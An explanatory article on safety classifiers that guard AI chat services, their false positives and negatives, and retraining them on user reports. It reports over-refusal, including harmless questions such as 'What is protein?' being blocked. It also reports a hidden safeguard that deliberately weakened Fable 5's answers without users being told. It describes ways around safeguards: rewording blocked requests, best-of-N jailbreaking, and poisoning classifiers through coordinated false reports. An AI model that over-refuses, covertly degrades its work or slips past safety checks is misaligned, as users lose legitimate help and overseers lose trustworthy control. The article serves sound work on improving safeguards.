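# Retraining AI safety classifiers on user reports of their mistakes

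## Safety classifiers, their two kinds of error, and the reporting loop

A safety classifier is a model that decides whether a request to an AI system, or the system's output, is allowed, blocked, rerouted or sent for review. It runs alongside the chat model that answers users, and companies use it to keep the system from helping with weapons, hacking, self-harm and similar things. Every classifier mistakenly blocks some ordinary questions and lets some harmful requests through. Developers therefore ask for user reports and use them to improve the next version. A user report is a user's claim that one classifier decision was wrong, in either direction.

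The practice dates back at least to ChatGPT's launch post, in which OpenAI (2022) warned that its moderation filter would have "some false negatives and positives for now" and encouraged users to report them. The filter used GPT-based classifiers for sexual, hateful, violent and self-harm content, which OpenAI had introduced that August in *New and improved content moderation tooling* (2022).

### From text to decision

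Many safety classifiers today are built from language models and are called guard models. An input guard reads the user's prompt before the chat model answers, and an output guard reads the answer. An innocent-looking request can still produce a harmful answer, which is the reason Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* gives for having both. Artificial Analysis made this comparison in partnership with the chip maker NVIDIA, which has its own guard models in the test. Some guards read the prompt and the answer together, and some checks cover more than that. According to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, the checks on Fable 5 cover everything the model reads, including memory, files and web search results. Text that the user never typed can therefore trigger a block, and a user who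 reports the block may not know what caused it.

The classifier's raw output is a score. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, set out how a guard model arrives at one. Like any language model, it assigns a number (a logit, written z) to each word that could come next. To get a score, one takes the logits of the two possible verdicts, "safe" and "unsafe", ignores all other words, and rescales:

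score = e^z(unsafe) / (e^z(safe) + e^z(unsafe))

If the logit for "unsafe" is 2 higher than the logit for "safe", the score comes out at 0.88.

A classifier score of 0.88 often doesn't mean an 88% probability of harm. Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on twelve datasets and found that several gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence, whether or not their accuracy justified it. On prompts, even the best-calibrated model had an average gap of 14.4 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are dated, but a developer still has to check what a score of 0.9 means on real content before relying on it.

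The threshold is the score above which content is flagged. Lowering it catches more harmful content but also flags more acceptable content. Because the scores are hard to interpret directly, a developer can choose the threshold by its effects. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tuned several of Anthropic's classifiers so that each flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and then measured how much harm each one caught at that setting.

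Deployed systems often use more than one score and one cut-off. The basic version of the guard in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) computes a series of scores for each answer and flags it if any single score reaches 0.91 or three in a row reach 0.86. The production system that Cunningham and colleagues describe has two stages. A classifier that uses very little compute scores all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger one, and a weighted mix of the two scores decides those cases.

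The response to a flag also varies. The service may refuse outright, hold the content for review, or send the request to a less capable model, which is called a fallback. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, falls back by default to one of the company's Opus models and shows the user a notice. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that attempts to extract Opus 5's internal reasoning are blocked outright, with no fallback. A fallback inconveniences a wrongly flagged user less than a refusal does, which makes a broad classifier easier to defend. Anthropic describes the Fable 5 safeguards as "intentionally broad". Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that, at launch, a journalist's question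 "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade.

A chat model also refuses some requests without any classifier involved, because it learns to do so in training. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports results on 100 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones. The chat model alone refused 8. With an 8-billion-parameter guard model added, 26 went unanswered, so the guard accounts for roughly 18 of the failures. Users see no answer in either case and may well report both kinds of failure, but retraining the classifier can't fix the chat model's 8 refusals.

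### Two kinds of error, counted

In an invented example, a chat service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its classifier flags 95% of the harmful requests (its recall) and 0.5% of the acceptable ones (its false-positive rate).

With that recall, the classifier catches 950 harmful requests a day and misses 50, which are false negatives. It also flags 0.5% of the 999,000 acceptable requests, and those 4,995 are false positives. Of the 5,945 requests it flags, 950 are harmful. Precision, the share of flagged content that is harmful, is therefore about 16%, so roughly five flags in six are mistakes.

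How can a classifier with a false-positive rate of half a percent be wrong most of the time it fires? The two rates apply to groups of very different size. Ninety-five per cent of a thousand is a small number next to half a per cent of nearly a million. Writing π for the share of requests that are harmful, R for recall and F for the false-positive rate:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

The table keeps the same classifier and changes only how common harm is.

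| Harmful share of requests | Rightly flagged, per million | Wrongly flagged, per million | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54.7% | 519,650 | 2,265 | 99.6% |
| 7% | 66,500 | 4,650 | 93% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 4,950 | 66% |
| 0.1% (the invented service) | 950 | 4,995 | 16% |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 5,000 | 1.9% |

Better recall would barely improve precision, which would rise to only 17% even if the classifier caught all 1,000 harmful requests. To make even half the flags correct at the original recall, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate to under 0.1%, about a fifth of its present value. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here, because a classifier that flagged nothing would be right 99.9% of the time, while this one is right 99.5% of the time.

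A classifier with 16% precision can still be worth using. This one wrongly flags one acceptable request in 200. Many people would accept that error rate if the 950 requests it rightly stops concerned biological weapons, but not if they concerned profanity. Artificial Analysis similarly recommends that consumer chat and creative tools lean towards letting content through, and that clinical tools and child safety lean towards blocking it.

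### How often current guard models err

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 openly available guard models on 79,331 English prompts in eight categories, including violence, hate speech and self-harm. Recall, the share of harmful prompts a model flagged, ranged from 84% for Alibaba's Qwen Guard to 16% for a small model specialised in hate speech. Size did not predict recall, which was 25% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard, the largest model tested.

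Harsh and colleagues treat recall as the most important measure, arguing that a miss does more damage than a wrong flag. But their own counts show that recall alone is not enough. Qwen Guard flagged about 46% of the items labelled safe. At that rate, it would stop some 460,000 acceptable requests a day at the invented service, making the chatbot unworkable. Part of Qwen Guard's lead also comes from counting its middle verdict, "controversial", as unsafe, which raised recall from 47% to 84% but lowered precision from 89% to 69%.

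The 46% also deserves some suspicion, because all the safe items come from a single dataset, where an automatic toxicity score of 0.5 divides safe from unsafe. A guard that flags a prompt scored 0.49 is therefore counted as wrong. When Harsh and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7, the unsafe share of the benchmark fell from 90.6% to 24.5%, and Qwen Guard's precision fell from 96.5% to 33.8%, even though the model's verdicts stayed the same. Even the standard version's unsafe share of 54.7% is far higher than in ordinary use. In ToxicChat, a set of real prompts to a public chatbot demo, about 7% are toxic.

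Other tests from 2026 give lower error rates, though some come from the guards' makers. *Exstill* (2026) reports that its own guard flags 9.8% of harmless items, compared with 17.8% to 29.2% for GPT-OSS Safeguard and two Qwen models. The input guard that accompanies *HaloGuard 2.0* has a false-positive rate of 4.3%, recall of 90.5% and precision of 91.8% on seven benchmarks. With the same false-positive rate and recall, the invented service would wrongly flag about 43,000 requests a day and catch 905 harmful ones, a precision of 2%.

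That last calculation is probably too pessimistic, because benchmarks contain far more borderline material than daily traffic does. On five datasets of school mathematics, programming tasks and general questions, Meta's Llama-Guard-3-8B flagged under 0.1% of items, according to the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026). The rate can vary greatly with the kind of acceptable content tested. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports a test of IBM's Granite guard on harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks on AI systems. The classifier flagged 1.77% of the prompts with one such word and 10.62% of those with three. Wrong flags cluster around certain vocabulary and subjects, so a person who works in one of those subjects may encounter them daily while most users never see one.

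Figures from live services are scarcer. Cunningham and colleagues tested their production system on real Claude traffic through December 2025, alongside the live service, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. Even if every flag was wrong, the false-positive rate on that traffic would be about 0.05%, a tenth of the invented service's rate. But the system covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the flag rate does not show which flags were mistakes.

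### The reporting loop

User reports are one way to find a classifier's mistakes. Suppose a pharmacy student asks an AI service how much of a common painkiller damages the liver. The classifier scores the question above the threshold, and the service blocks it. The student objects through a feedback button. If she also asks the company to reverse the decision, her report is an appeal. Before anyone uses the report, a reviewer checks her question against the written policy, the rules for what the classifier should flag (Anthropic calls its version a constitution). This check is called adjudication. The policy permits questions about medicine safety, so the reviewer labels the request acceptable.

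The obvious next step is to add the student's question and others like it to the training data, but the developer could also move the threshold or rewrite an unclear rule. The developer must then compare the new version with the old one on a frozen test set of reviewed examples kept out of training, because a change that allows the student's question may also allow a poisoner's. If the new version passes, the company releases it, and its decisions lead to the next round of reports. A report of a false negative, such as one from a user who received instructions the service should have withheld, goes through the same process but leads to the opposite label.

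User reports come from production traffic, which could make them useful for training classifiers. Anthropic's classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++* learn from synthetic examples that a pipeline generates from the constitution, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest that data closer to production traffic could yield better classifiers. Reports also keep arriving as subjects and safeguards change. In June 2026, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers against new threats, so the mistakes may change from month to month. User reports can reveal errors that no developer would think to test for, perhaps including one on the question "What is protein?" In 2022, OpenAI hoped feedback would reveal problems it did not yet know about.

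It is harder to tell how much reports contribute in practice. Anthropic says on its help pages that reports of wrong blocks help it narrow its safeguards, but gives no figure. The protein question was getting a normal answer within days, but Understanding AI does not connect the fix to any report. For the August 2026 revision of Fable 5's biology classifier, NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards* mentions feedback from internal and external experts.

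One worry about the loop is that user reports can produce wrong labels, known as label noise. People whose harmful requests are blocked may complain too. If all 5,945 flagged users of the hypothetical service were equally likely to complain, about one complaint in six would concern a request that the classifier had correctly blocked. A developer who accepted every complaint would then train the next version to let those requests through. Honest users can also be wrong, because they may not know the policy or may be complaining about a refusal by the chat model rather than the classifier.

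The other worry is that the signal from user reports can drift or be deliberately manipulated. Users can only contest blocks that happened, so the current classifier influences which examples are used to train the next one. This creates a feedback loop in which an early bias can grow. Someone can also deliberately file false reports to get wrong examples into the training data and change what the classifier learns, which is a form of poisoning. Organised attackers are a real concern. Anthropic charges for some blocked requests and says it does so to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. A feedback button gives the same attackers a way to target the next classifier as well as the current one.

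## Collecting reports from users

### Telling users that a classifier acted

Users can only report decisions they can see. Anthropic ran into this problem when it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Most of the model's safeguards showed a notice when they acted, but the one against frontier LLM development (work such as building the infrastructure that trains the largest language models) did not. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Fable 5 still answered when it detected such a request, but the safeguard was designed to weaken the answer. Anthropic disclosed this in one paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, a document about its safety testing, and estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

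AI researchers objected within hours, and by the next day Anthropic had promised to make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would openly fall back to Opus 4.8. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, customers who build Claude into their own software through the API would get a reason for each refusal. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the new behaviour under June 11.

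*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's reason for hiding the safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower, and Anthropic said this let it ship quickly with "very few false positives". The point about probing is sound, since someone who sees every block can keep rewording a request until one version gets through. But users could not test the claim about false positives. A researcher who got a weak answer would probably have blamed the model, if she noticed at all, and her report would have looked like a complaint about quality.

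Suppose the invented service also ran a silent classifier that acted on 0.03% of its million daily requests, or 300 a day. The company would get almost no usable reports about these requests, whether 3 or 290 of them were mistakes. It could still look for mistakes by reviewing a sample itself.

OpenAI had a smaller gap of the same kind. When it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it began sending suspicious cybersecurity traffic in Codex, its coding tool, to a less capable model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that at first only the alpha version of the command-line program notified users when this happened, and that the other versions were due to follow within days. API logs did show which model had answered.

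A notice also has to tell the user what the decision was about. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, API customers receive a message ID, a category such as "cyber" or "bio", and a short explanation. After a fallback, the response also names the model that answered. If a refusal fits no named category, the category and explanation are left empty.

OpenAI's notices are vaguer. As of June 2026, OpenAI might tell a user only that a request needed additional safety checks, or that "This content can't be shown". The cause could be the request, the response, or a high volume of risky-looking cybersecurity or biology requests from the same account. In the last case, the extra checks could run on every request from that account. A security engineer whose question about a recipe is delayed might therefore report that question, even though her security work the day before triggered the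 check.

Fallbacks can cause similar confusion. After a fallback, the Claude apps keep the conversation on the less capable model until the user switches back. For API customers who have set up fallbacks, later requests in the conversation may go straight to the fallback model for about an hour, without the original model running. A user who complains about the fifth answer may therefore be objecting to a decision about the second.

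### Where the control sits and what it asks for

The simplest control is in OpenAI's Playground, a web tool for trying out its models. OpenAI's *Why are Playground outputs misclassified as unsafe?* tells users to click a thumbs-down next to the moderation warning and says they can add a comment. Because the button is beside the warning, the report attaches to the right decision. Codex users have to type the command /feedback to report a false positive. The instructions for that command still name GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI has since replaced, so some details may be out of date.

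Anthropic asks users of its Fable and Opus models to report wrong blocks through "Send feedback", which was still the channel in October 2026. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, also has a /feedback command, but the security documentation recommends it for suspicious behaviour and does not mention wrong blocks. Anthropic's Usage Policy, as reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, offers a thumbs-down button and an email address for reporting inaccurate, biased or harmful outputs. Harmful outputs include the classifier's false negatives, so users have separate instructions for reporting false negatives and wrong blocks.

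Reporting is harder for people who use Claude through another company's app. The API returns the refusal to the app, and the app's maker decides what the user sees. Any report to Anthropic then has to come from the maker.

Anthropic has also changed how makers can report mistakes. In July 2026, its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* offered a "report or appeal form" to approved security professionals whose legitimate work was still blocked. In October, Anthropic rewrote that page as *Cyber Verification Program* and dropped the form. It now advises approved users who are blocked to check that their administrator has given them access and that their work falls within their access level. For one category of API refusal, requests for the model's internal reasoning, Anthropic tells developers to reword the prompt and, if that fails, to contact support with the request ID.

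Microsoft asks for much more. Its Azure AI Content Safety service sells classifiers to businesses, and in June 2026 its instructions for handling mistakes began with work for the customer:

1. Compare the flagged content with Microsoft's definitions of each harm category and severity level, to confirm that there is a mistake.
2. Try a different severity threshold. For missed harm, a list of blocked terms is another option.
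3. If the standard categories don't fit, build a custom one.
4. If none of this works, send the support team a documented case. It should contain the content and its context, the reason the service gave for the flag, an explanation of why the decision was wrong, the adjustments already tried, and screenshots or logs.

OpenAI also has a slower route for reporting clearly harmless or authorised requests that it repeatedly blocks. It asks users to send its support team the exact safety message, the model and product, the date, time and time zone, the request ID, the workspace and a short redacted description of the task.

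A user can give a thumbs-down in a second, but the developer learns little from it except that somebody objected. A documented case contains an argument that a reviewer can check, but few people will write one over a single blocked question. Under Microsoft's procedure, a customer who solves the problem by changing its own threshold has no reason to contact Microsoft, so the company may never learn of the mistake, while other customers keep encountering it.

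A better design would put one button beside the notice and then ask one optional question about why the user thinks the decision was wrong. The service already records which model ran, when, and on what message. It can add these to the report, so users shouldn't have to look up details such as their time zone.

### Answers and reversals

These channels mostly take reports about single requests without offering an appeal. OpenAI says a thumbs-down helps it improve its systems but does not immediately remove account-level checks. These checks are temporary and end once recent activity no longer meets the criteria, though new requests that look risky can extend them. Anthropic does not promise a reply to reports of wrong blocks.

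Appeals mainly concern accounts. Anthropic has a form for people whose accounts it has banned, a "Request a review" button for members of an organisation it has put on hold, and an email address for anyone who disputes a warning. In November 2026 it was telling users to expect slower replies than normal. Tom's Hardware covered a case from April 2026 in which a company lost access to more than 60 accounts and could appeal only through a Google Form. Anthropic restored the service, but the only apparent explanation was that the ban had been a false positive, so the company learned almost nothing about what to avoid next time.

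The lack of an appeal may not matter much to a user who has a single question blocked. The pharmacy student can reword her question or, on a service with a fallback, read another model's answer within seconds. An appeal that succeeded the following week would come after her exam.

The developer loses more than users do when there are no appeals, because someone has to decide an appeal, while a report with no promised answer can sit unread and never improve the classifier. A company that offers no appeals for single requests therefore has to set aside reviewers' time for reports, even though no user is waiting for an answer.

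Both companies also offer verified access, which relaxes the safeguards for people with a professional need. Security professionals can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which aims to respond within seven business days, and OpenAI has a similar scheme called Trusted Access. This helps a professional network tester far more than a feedback button does, but it leaves the classifier unchanged for everyone else. The companies also lose the reports these experts would have sent explaining why particular blocks were wrong.

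### What to store with a report

A reviewer who opens a report days later has to reconstruct the decision. The table shows a useful record, with illustrative values for the pharmacy student at the invented service.

| Field | The student's report | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Content and context | Her question about painkillers, two earlier messages, no files or search results | Shows everything the classifier read |
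| Action | Input guard blocked the question; the chat model never ran | Rules out a refusal by the chat model |
| Classifier version | Version 14, web app | Shows whether a newer version has already fixed the mistake |
| Score and threshold | 0.93 against 0.90 | Separates borderline cases from confident mistakes |
| Rule triggered | Poisons and toxic doses | Points to the part of the written policy to check |
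| User's reason | "I'm revising for a pharmacology exam" | Gives the reviewer a claim to weigh |
| Account history | Two years old, no earlier flags, no special access | Helps explain why the same text can get different decisions |
| Request ID and time | Added automatically | Links the report to the service's logs |
| Permissions | Review yes, training yes; delete after one year | Limits what the company may do with the text |

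The classifier version matters because a company may run several at once. When Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology classifier on August 6, 2026, the change reached its own apps and platform first and was due to reach the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds later. For a time, two people could have asked the same question and had it checked by different versions. Without the version, a developer can't tell whether it has already fixed the reported problem.

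Account history belongs in the record because it can affect the decision. Anthropic says it factors "account trust signals" into its safeguards to reduce false positives, so a request that passes from one account might not pass from another. But history can also mislead a reviewer, because a trusted customer can send a harmful request and a person with ten earlier flags can send a harmless one. It would be safer for the reviewer to judge the text before opening the history.

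The service should store the score but probably should not show it to the user. An attacker who saw the score fall from 0.93 to 0.91 after changing a word would know that the change had helped. Anthropic's API gives a category and an explanation for a refusal, but no score or classifier version. The category reveals much less to an attacker, and it is enough to show an honest user what kind of request the classifier detected.

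### Retention, consent and business customers

A request ID is useful only while somebody still has the request. Some businesses have zero data retention agreements, under which Anthropic does not store their prompts and outputs. Anthropic introduced an exception to these agreements with Fable 5. It announced in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that from June 9, 2026, prompts and outputs from its most capable models would be retained for 30 days on every platform. Nothing changed for consumer accounts, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

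The stated aim was to catch misuse that shows up only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one will work. Anthropic says its staff cannot read the retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain circumstances, such as when an automated system has flagged the content, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic automatically deletes the data after 30 days unless a safety system has flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

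It is less clear how far this data can help correct a classifier. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) lists reducing false positives among the stated purposes of the retention. Forrester also reports Anthropic's assurance that the data will not train new Claude models, but this may not rule out training the safety classifiers that run beside them. Even if it does, a developer who is allowed to read a wrongly blocked request could write a new example of the same kind and train on that.

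Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, found the rule hard to accept. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that the rule led companies such as Microsoft to restrict internal use of the models, and that OpenAI announced a way to monitor safety without retaining customers' prompts. Anthropic changed course at the start of September. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. Automated systems still check that data for misuse, but the flags go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to review them.

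The headline of Willing's article overstates the change. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed retention of at least 30 days as the default, including for the new Fable 5.2. Eligible customers could choose zero retention until the new system was ready.

The new arrangement can keep reports of mistakes from reaching Anthropic. Anthropic says that human reviewers add value by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives. Under the new system, the reviewer may work for a bank, and Anthropic won't learn which flags she cleared unless the bank tells it. Under zero-retention agreements, Anthropic still keeps the classifier's results, so it can know that a classifier fired without having the text that triggered it. A customer who wants to report the mistake has to send the text again, and the employee making the report may have no right to share a client's or patient's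 details.

Consent is also a problem with reports from ordinary users. Someone who clicks a thumbs-down has asked the company to look at a decision, but she may not have agreed to let the company train on her conversation or keep it for years in a frozen test set. The company can ask for those permissions separately on the form, but it can't get permission that way from other people whose information appears in the conversation, such as the author of a pasted email.

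Redaction helps protect sensitive information, and OpenAI tells users to leave passwords, proprietary data and other sensitive information out of support requests. But redaction can also remove the words that triggered the classifier. If a reviewer runs the redacted version and gets a low score, she may wrongly conclude that the problem is fixed. The service should keep the original score with the report and check whether the redacted text still triggers a flag before using it as an example.

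If a service deletes requests automatically, reviewers have limited time to find the one a user reported. For example, if it keeps requests for 30 days and a report arrives on day 25, the reviewer has five days to find the original. The service can avoid this deadline by asking the user's permission to copy the relevant content into a separate store when she files the report, and giving the copy its own deletion date.

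### Complaints under the EU's Digital Services Act

EU law requires some online services to have an appeals process. Article 20 of the 2022 Digital Services Act applies to online platforms, which the Act defines as services that store information at a user's request and also share it with the public, such as social networks, online marketplaces and app stores. Most small companies are exempt.

A platform must let users complain electronically and free of charge for at least six months after it informs them of a decision. Users can complain about decisions to remove or hide content, suspend a service or an account, or stop someone earning money from their content. A person who reported illegal content can also complain if the platform left it up.

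The platform must handle complaints promptly and without discrimination, and must reverse a decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds. It must also give the user reasons for the outcome and tell them about other ways to challenge it, including out-of-court dispute settlement.

Article 20 requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make those decisions solely by automated means. A classifier can still remove a post without a person looking at it first, but if the author complains, the platform can't simply run the post through a second classifier and send back the result.

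Article 20 probably doesn't give users a right to complain when a classifier blocks a question in an ordinary chatbot conversation, because it covers only online platforms and the conversation isn't disseminated to the public. A chatbot that searches the web might count as an online search engine, but the Act treats search engines as a separate category. Users may have a right to complain if the company removes something they published through the service, such as an image in a public gallery or a custom chatbot in a store.

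A chatbot company could still choose to follow the same rules, but 30-day retention would make that difficult. A user who complained in the fifth month would be contesting a decision about text the company had deleted months earlier.

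## What user reports reveal and what they miss

### Who reports and why

A chatbot company hears mostly from users whose requests it blocked, and seldom about harm it let through. On a social network, anyone who sees a threat or a scam can flag it, but a chatbot conversation is usually read only by the user. A user who wanted help with a phishing email and got it has no reason to tell the company that its classifier should have stopped him.

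People report a few of the harms that a classifier misses. A user may receive something disturbing she didn't ask for, or a parent may read a child's conversation. But someone who falls for a phishing email can report only the email, and rarely knows that a chatbot wrote it, let alone which one.

Employers may become a more useful third party. Abdullahi's *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* describes Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic opened as a public beta on November 23, 2026. Security teams at companies that use it review flagged transcripts and report back to Anthropic on them. A bank has good reason to report an intruder who is using its account to plan attacks. But its team starts from transcripts that the monitoring has already flagged, so it will rarely find a harm that the monitoring missed.

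Wrongly blocked users often have only a weak motive to complain, because rewording a question is usually quicker than explaining what went wrong. They are more likely to complain if the same block keeps interrupting their work, or if the mistake makes a good story. The protein question suited an article in Understanding AI because any reader could see that the classifier was wrong. A virologist's wrongly blocked question about viral vectors makes a duller story, and most readers couldn't tell whether the block was a mistake.

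Some rightly blocked users complain because they don't know the written policy or disagree with it. Others want the answer and lose nothing by reporting a mistake, and a few may coordinate false reports to shift the classifier. But a person planning a crime may not report a block, to avoid drawing attention to their account. It is hard to predict whether rightly or wrongly blocked users will complain more, and the value of the reports depends heavily on this.

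### What arrives at the invented service

Each day the hypothetical service wrongly blocks 4,995 requests and rightly blocks 950. Suppose 2% of the wrongly blocked users report the decision and 5% of the rightly blocked users do. The service receives about 100 valid reports and 48 invalid ones, so 32% are invalid. If 20% of the rightly blocked users report instead, invalid reports rise to 190, or 66% of the total.

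Write W for the number of wrong blocks, T for the number of right ones, and a and h for the shares of each group that report. Then:

invalid share = hT / (hT + aW)

Half the reports are invalid when h/a equals W/T, which here is about 5.3. Invalid reports would therefore outnumber valid ones only if rightly blocked users reported at more than five times the rate of wrongly blocked users. This threshold is high only because the classifier makes so many mistakes. If the developer cut the false-positive rate from 0.5% to 0.1%, wrong blocks would fall to 999 a day and valid reports to 20, while invalid reports would stay at 48.

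| Invented service | Valid reports | Invalid reports | Valid share of reports | Wrong share of blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of wrongly and 5% of rightly blocked users report | 100 | 48 | 68% | 84% |
| 2% and 20% report | 100 | 190 | 34% | 84% |
| 2% and 5% report, after the false-positive rate falls to 0.1% | 20 | 48 | 30% | 51% |

The share of reports that are valid is nearly the same in the last two rows, although one classifier makes five times as many wrong blocks as the other. A developer who tracked only that share could not tell whether the classifier had improved or different users were complaining. The number of valid reports falls in the last row, but it would also fall if honest users got tired of reporting.

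The 50 missed harms hardly appear in the reports. Even if somebody reported one in 50 of them, the service would get one such report a day, compared with 148 about blocks. A developer who treated the reports as representative of the classifier's mistakes would conclude that it is too strict and almost never too lenient. Retraining on that basis would tend to make it more lenient.

### How often companies overturn their decisions

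Anthropic's closest published figures cover banned accounts, not single blocked requests. For the first half of 2025, Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 bans, 35,000 appeals and about 1,000 overturned bans, so roughly 2.9% of appeals succeeded. In the second half, it received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, a success rate of 3.3%. For January to June 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million bans, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans, a success rate of 10.6%.

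The published totals don't show why the success rate tripled. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more generous. The mix of banned accounts may also have changed, since Anthropic bans accounts for breaching its terms of service and its rules on supported countries as well as for misuse. A ban for using Claude from an unsupported country may have nothing to do with a safety classifier.

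Social platforms overturn a much larger share. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed through the platforms' own complaint systems. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a blog's tally of the largest platforms' reports for the second half of 2025, gives a rate of 39.1%, or 17.7 million of 45.3 million complaints. That figure includes partial reversals, relies on self-reported data, and mostly reflects TikTok, Meta and Google.

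None of these percentages is an error rate. The error rate for bans is the number of wrongful bans divided by all bans, and only about 3.5% of the accounts Anthropic banned in early 2026 led to an appeal. Someone with a thousand spam accounts may not bother to appeal, and an honest user who has already moved to a competitor may not either. If every unappealed ban was correct, Anthropic wrongly banned about 0.4% of those accounts. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, the figure is 10.6%, or about 1.2 million accounts. Even this range is rough, because some of the appeals probably concern earlier bans and because the calculation assumes Anthropic decided the appeals correctly.

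Using an outside reviewer solves one of these problems, because the company no longer judges itself, but it can add another. Appeals Centre Europe settles disputes between users and platforms under the Digital Services Act. When a platform does not send the disputed content, the Centre decides for the user by default, which happens in a large number of cases according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). *EU moderation watchdog says social media giants hate taking down hate speech* reports that Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. A default decision doesn't show whether the suspension was right. When the Centre could see the content, it overturned 52% of decisions to remove it, but that rate can't be generalized to all removals because it covers only cases that users cared enough to take to an outside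 body.

Social platforms also provide some evidence on reports of missed harm, because third parties report content there. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (Arimont, 2026), a parliamentary question to the Commission, cites an investigation by HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse. Internal complaints about a platform's negative decision succeeded 24% of the time in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. After every available remedy had been used, the platforms had removed 57% of the reported illegal content. If HateAid judged the content correctly, many of the rejected complaints were valid, and a developer who treated rejection as proof that the content was acceptable would be training on wrong labels.

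### What a report adds beyond a count

The invented service doesn't need reports just to find examples of wrong blocks. A reviewer would find 100 wrong blocks in the 148 reports from the first row of the table, but about 124 in 148 blocked requests picked at random, because 84% of all blocks are wrong. Reports contain a higher share of wrong blocks than a random sample only when wrongly blocked users are more likely to report than rightly blocked ones, and the example assumes the opposite. But a report can also include the user's explanation, and the developer may learn something from it that the request alone doesn't show.

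Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend tested this idea on chat answers, not safety classifiers, in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026). They took 500 hard questions, mostly about software, mathematics and logic, with answers from OpenAI's o3 model. Gemini 3 Flash then wrote four flawed versions of each answer, 2,000 in total. Each version had a different kind of planted error, such as a missing crucial detail or a reversed condition. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the feedback a user might give. It and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then tried to improve each flawed answer with and without the feedback, and a stronger model checked whether the error was gone.

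Gemini fixed 86.3% of the errors on its own and 95.6% with feedback that explained the correction. Qwen gained far more, rising from 43% to 78% according to the paper's text, or from 49% to 81% according to one of its tables. Vaguer feedback helped less. When told only that something was wrong, which is about as much as a thumbs-down conveys, Gemini fixed 89.7% and Qwen 59.5%. When the feedback identified the problem but didn't solve it, they fixed 92.8% and about 66%. This supports asking users an optional question about why they object, though a thumbs-down alone also has some value.

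Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the test with 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations. Gemini's success rate rose from 70% to 89%, and Qwen's from 26% to 53%. These results are weaker evidence because the checking model scored whether a revision addressed the user's complaint, and the complaint may have been mistaken. A human check also agreed poorly with the model's scores. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors.

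Earlier work had found feedback unhelpful, partly because language models judged the revised answers and often preferred those written without feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues picked out the cases in which only the revision with feedback had fixed the error, so a good judge should always prefer it. The judge preferred it 55% of the time on Gemini's revisions of planted errors and 34% of the time on its revisions from real conversations. Models also judged less accurately on errors they could not fix without help. A user may therefore report an error that a model can neither find by itself nor recognise as fixed.

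If safety classifiers behave the same way, a developer who uses a language model to screen incoming reports could discard the most informative ones. The comparison needs care, though, because the study's feedback was cleaner than the reports a safety team receives, some of which are meant to mislead it. In the main experiment, the simulated users were always right, because the model that wrote their feedback had planted the error. For the real conversations, a filter kept only the 47.9% of feedback that would apply to anyone asking the same question. The models also used the feedback only to revise single answers. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect the benefit to carry over to training but did not test this.

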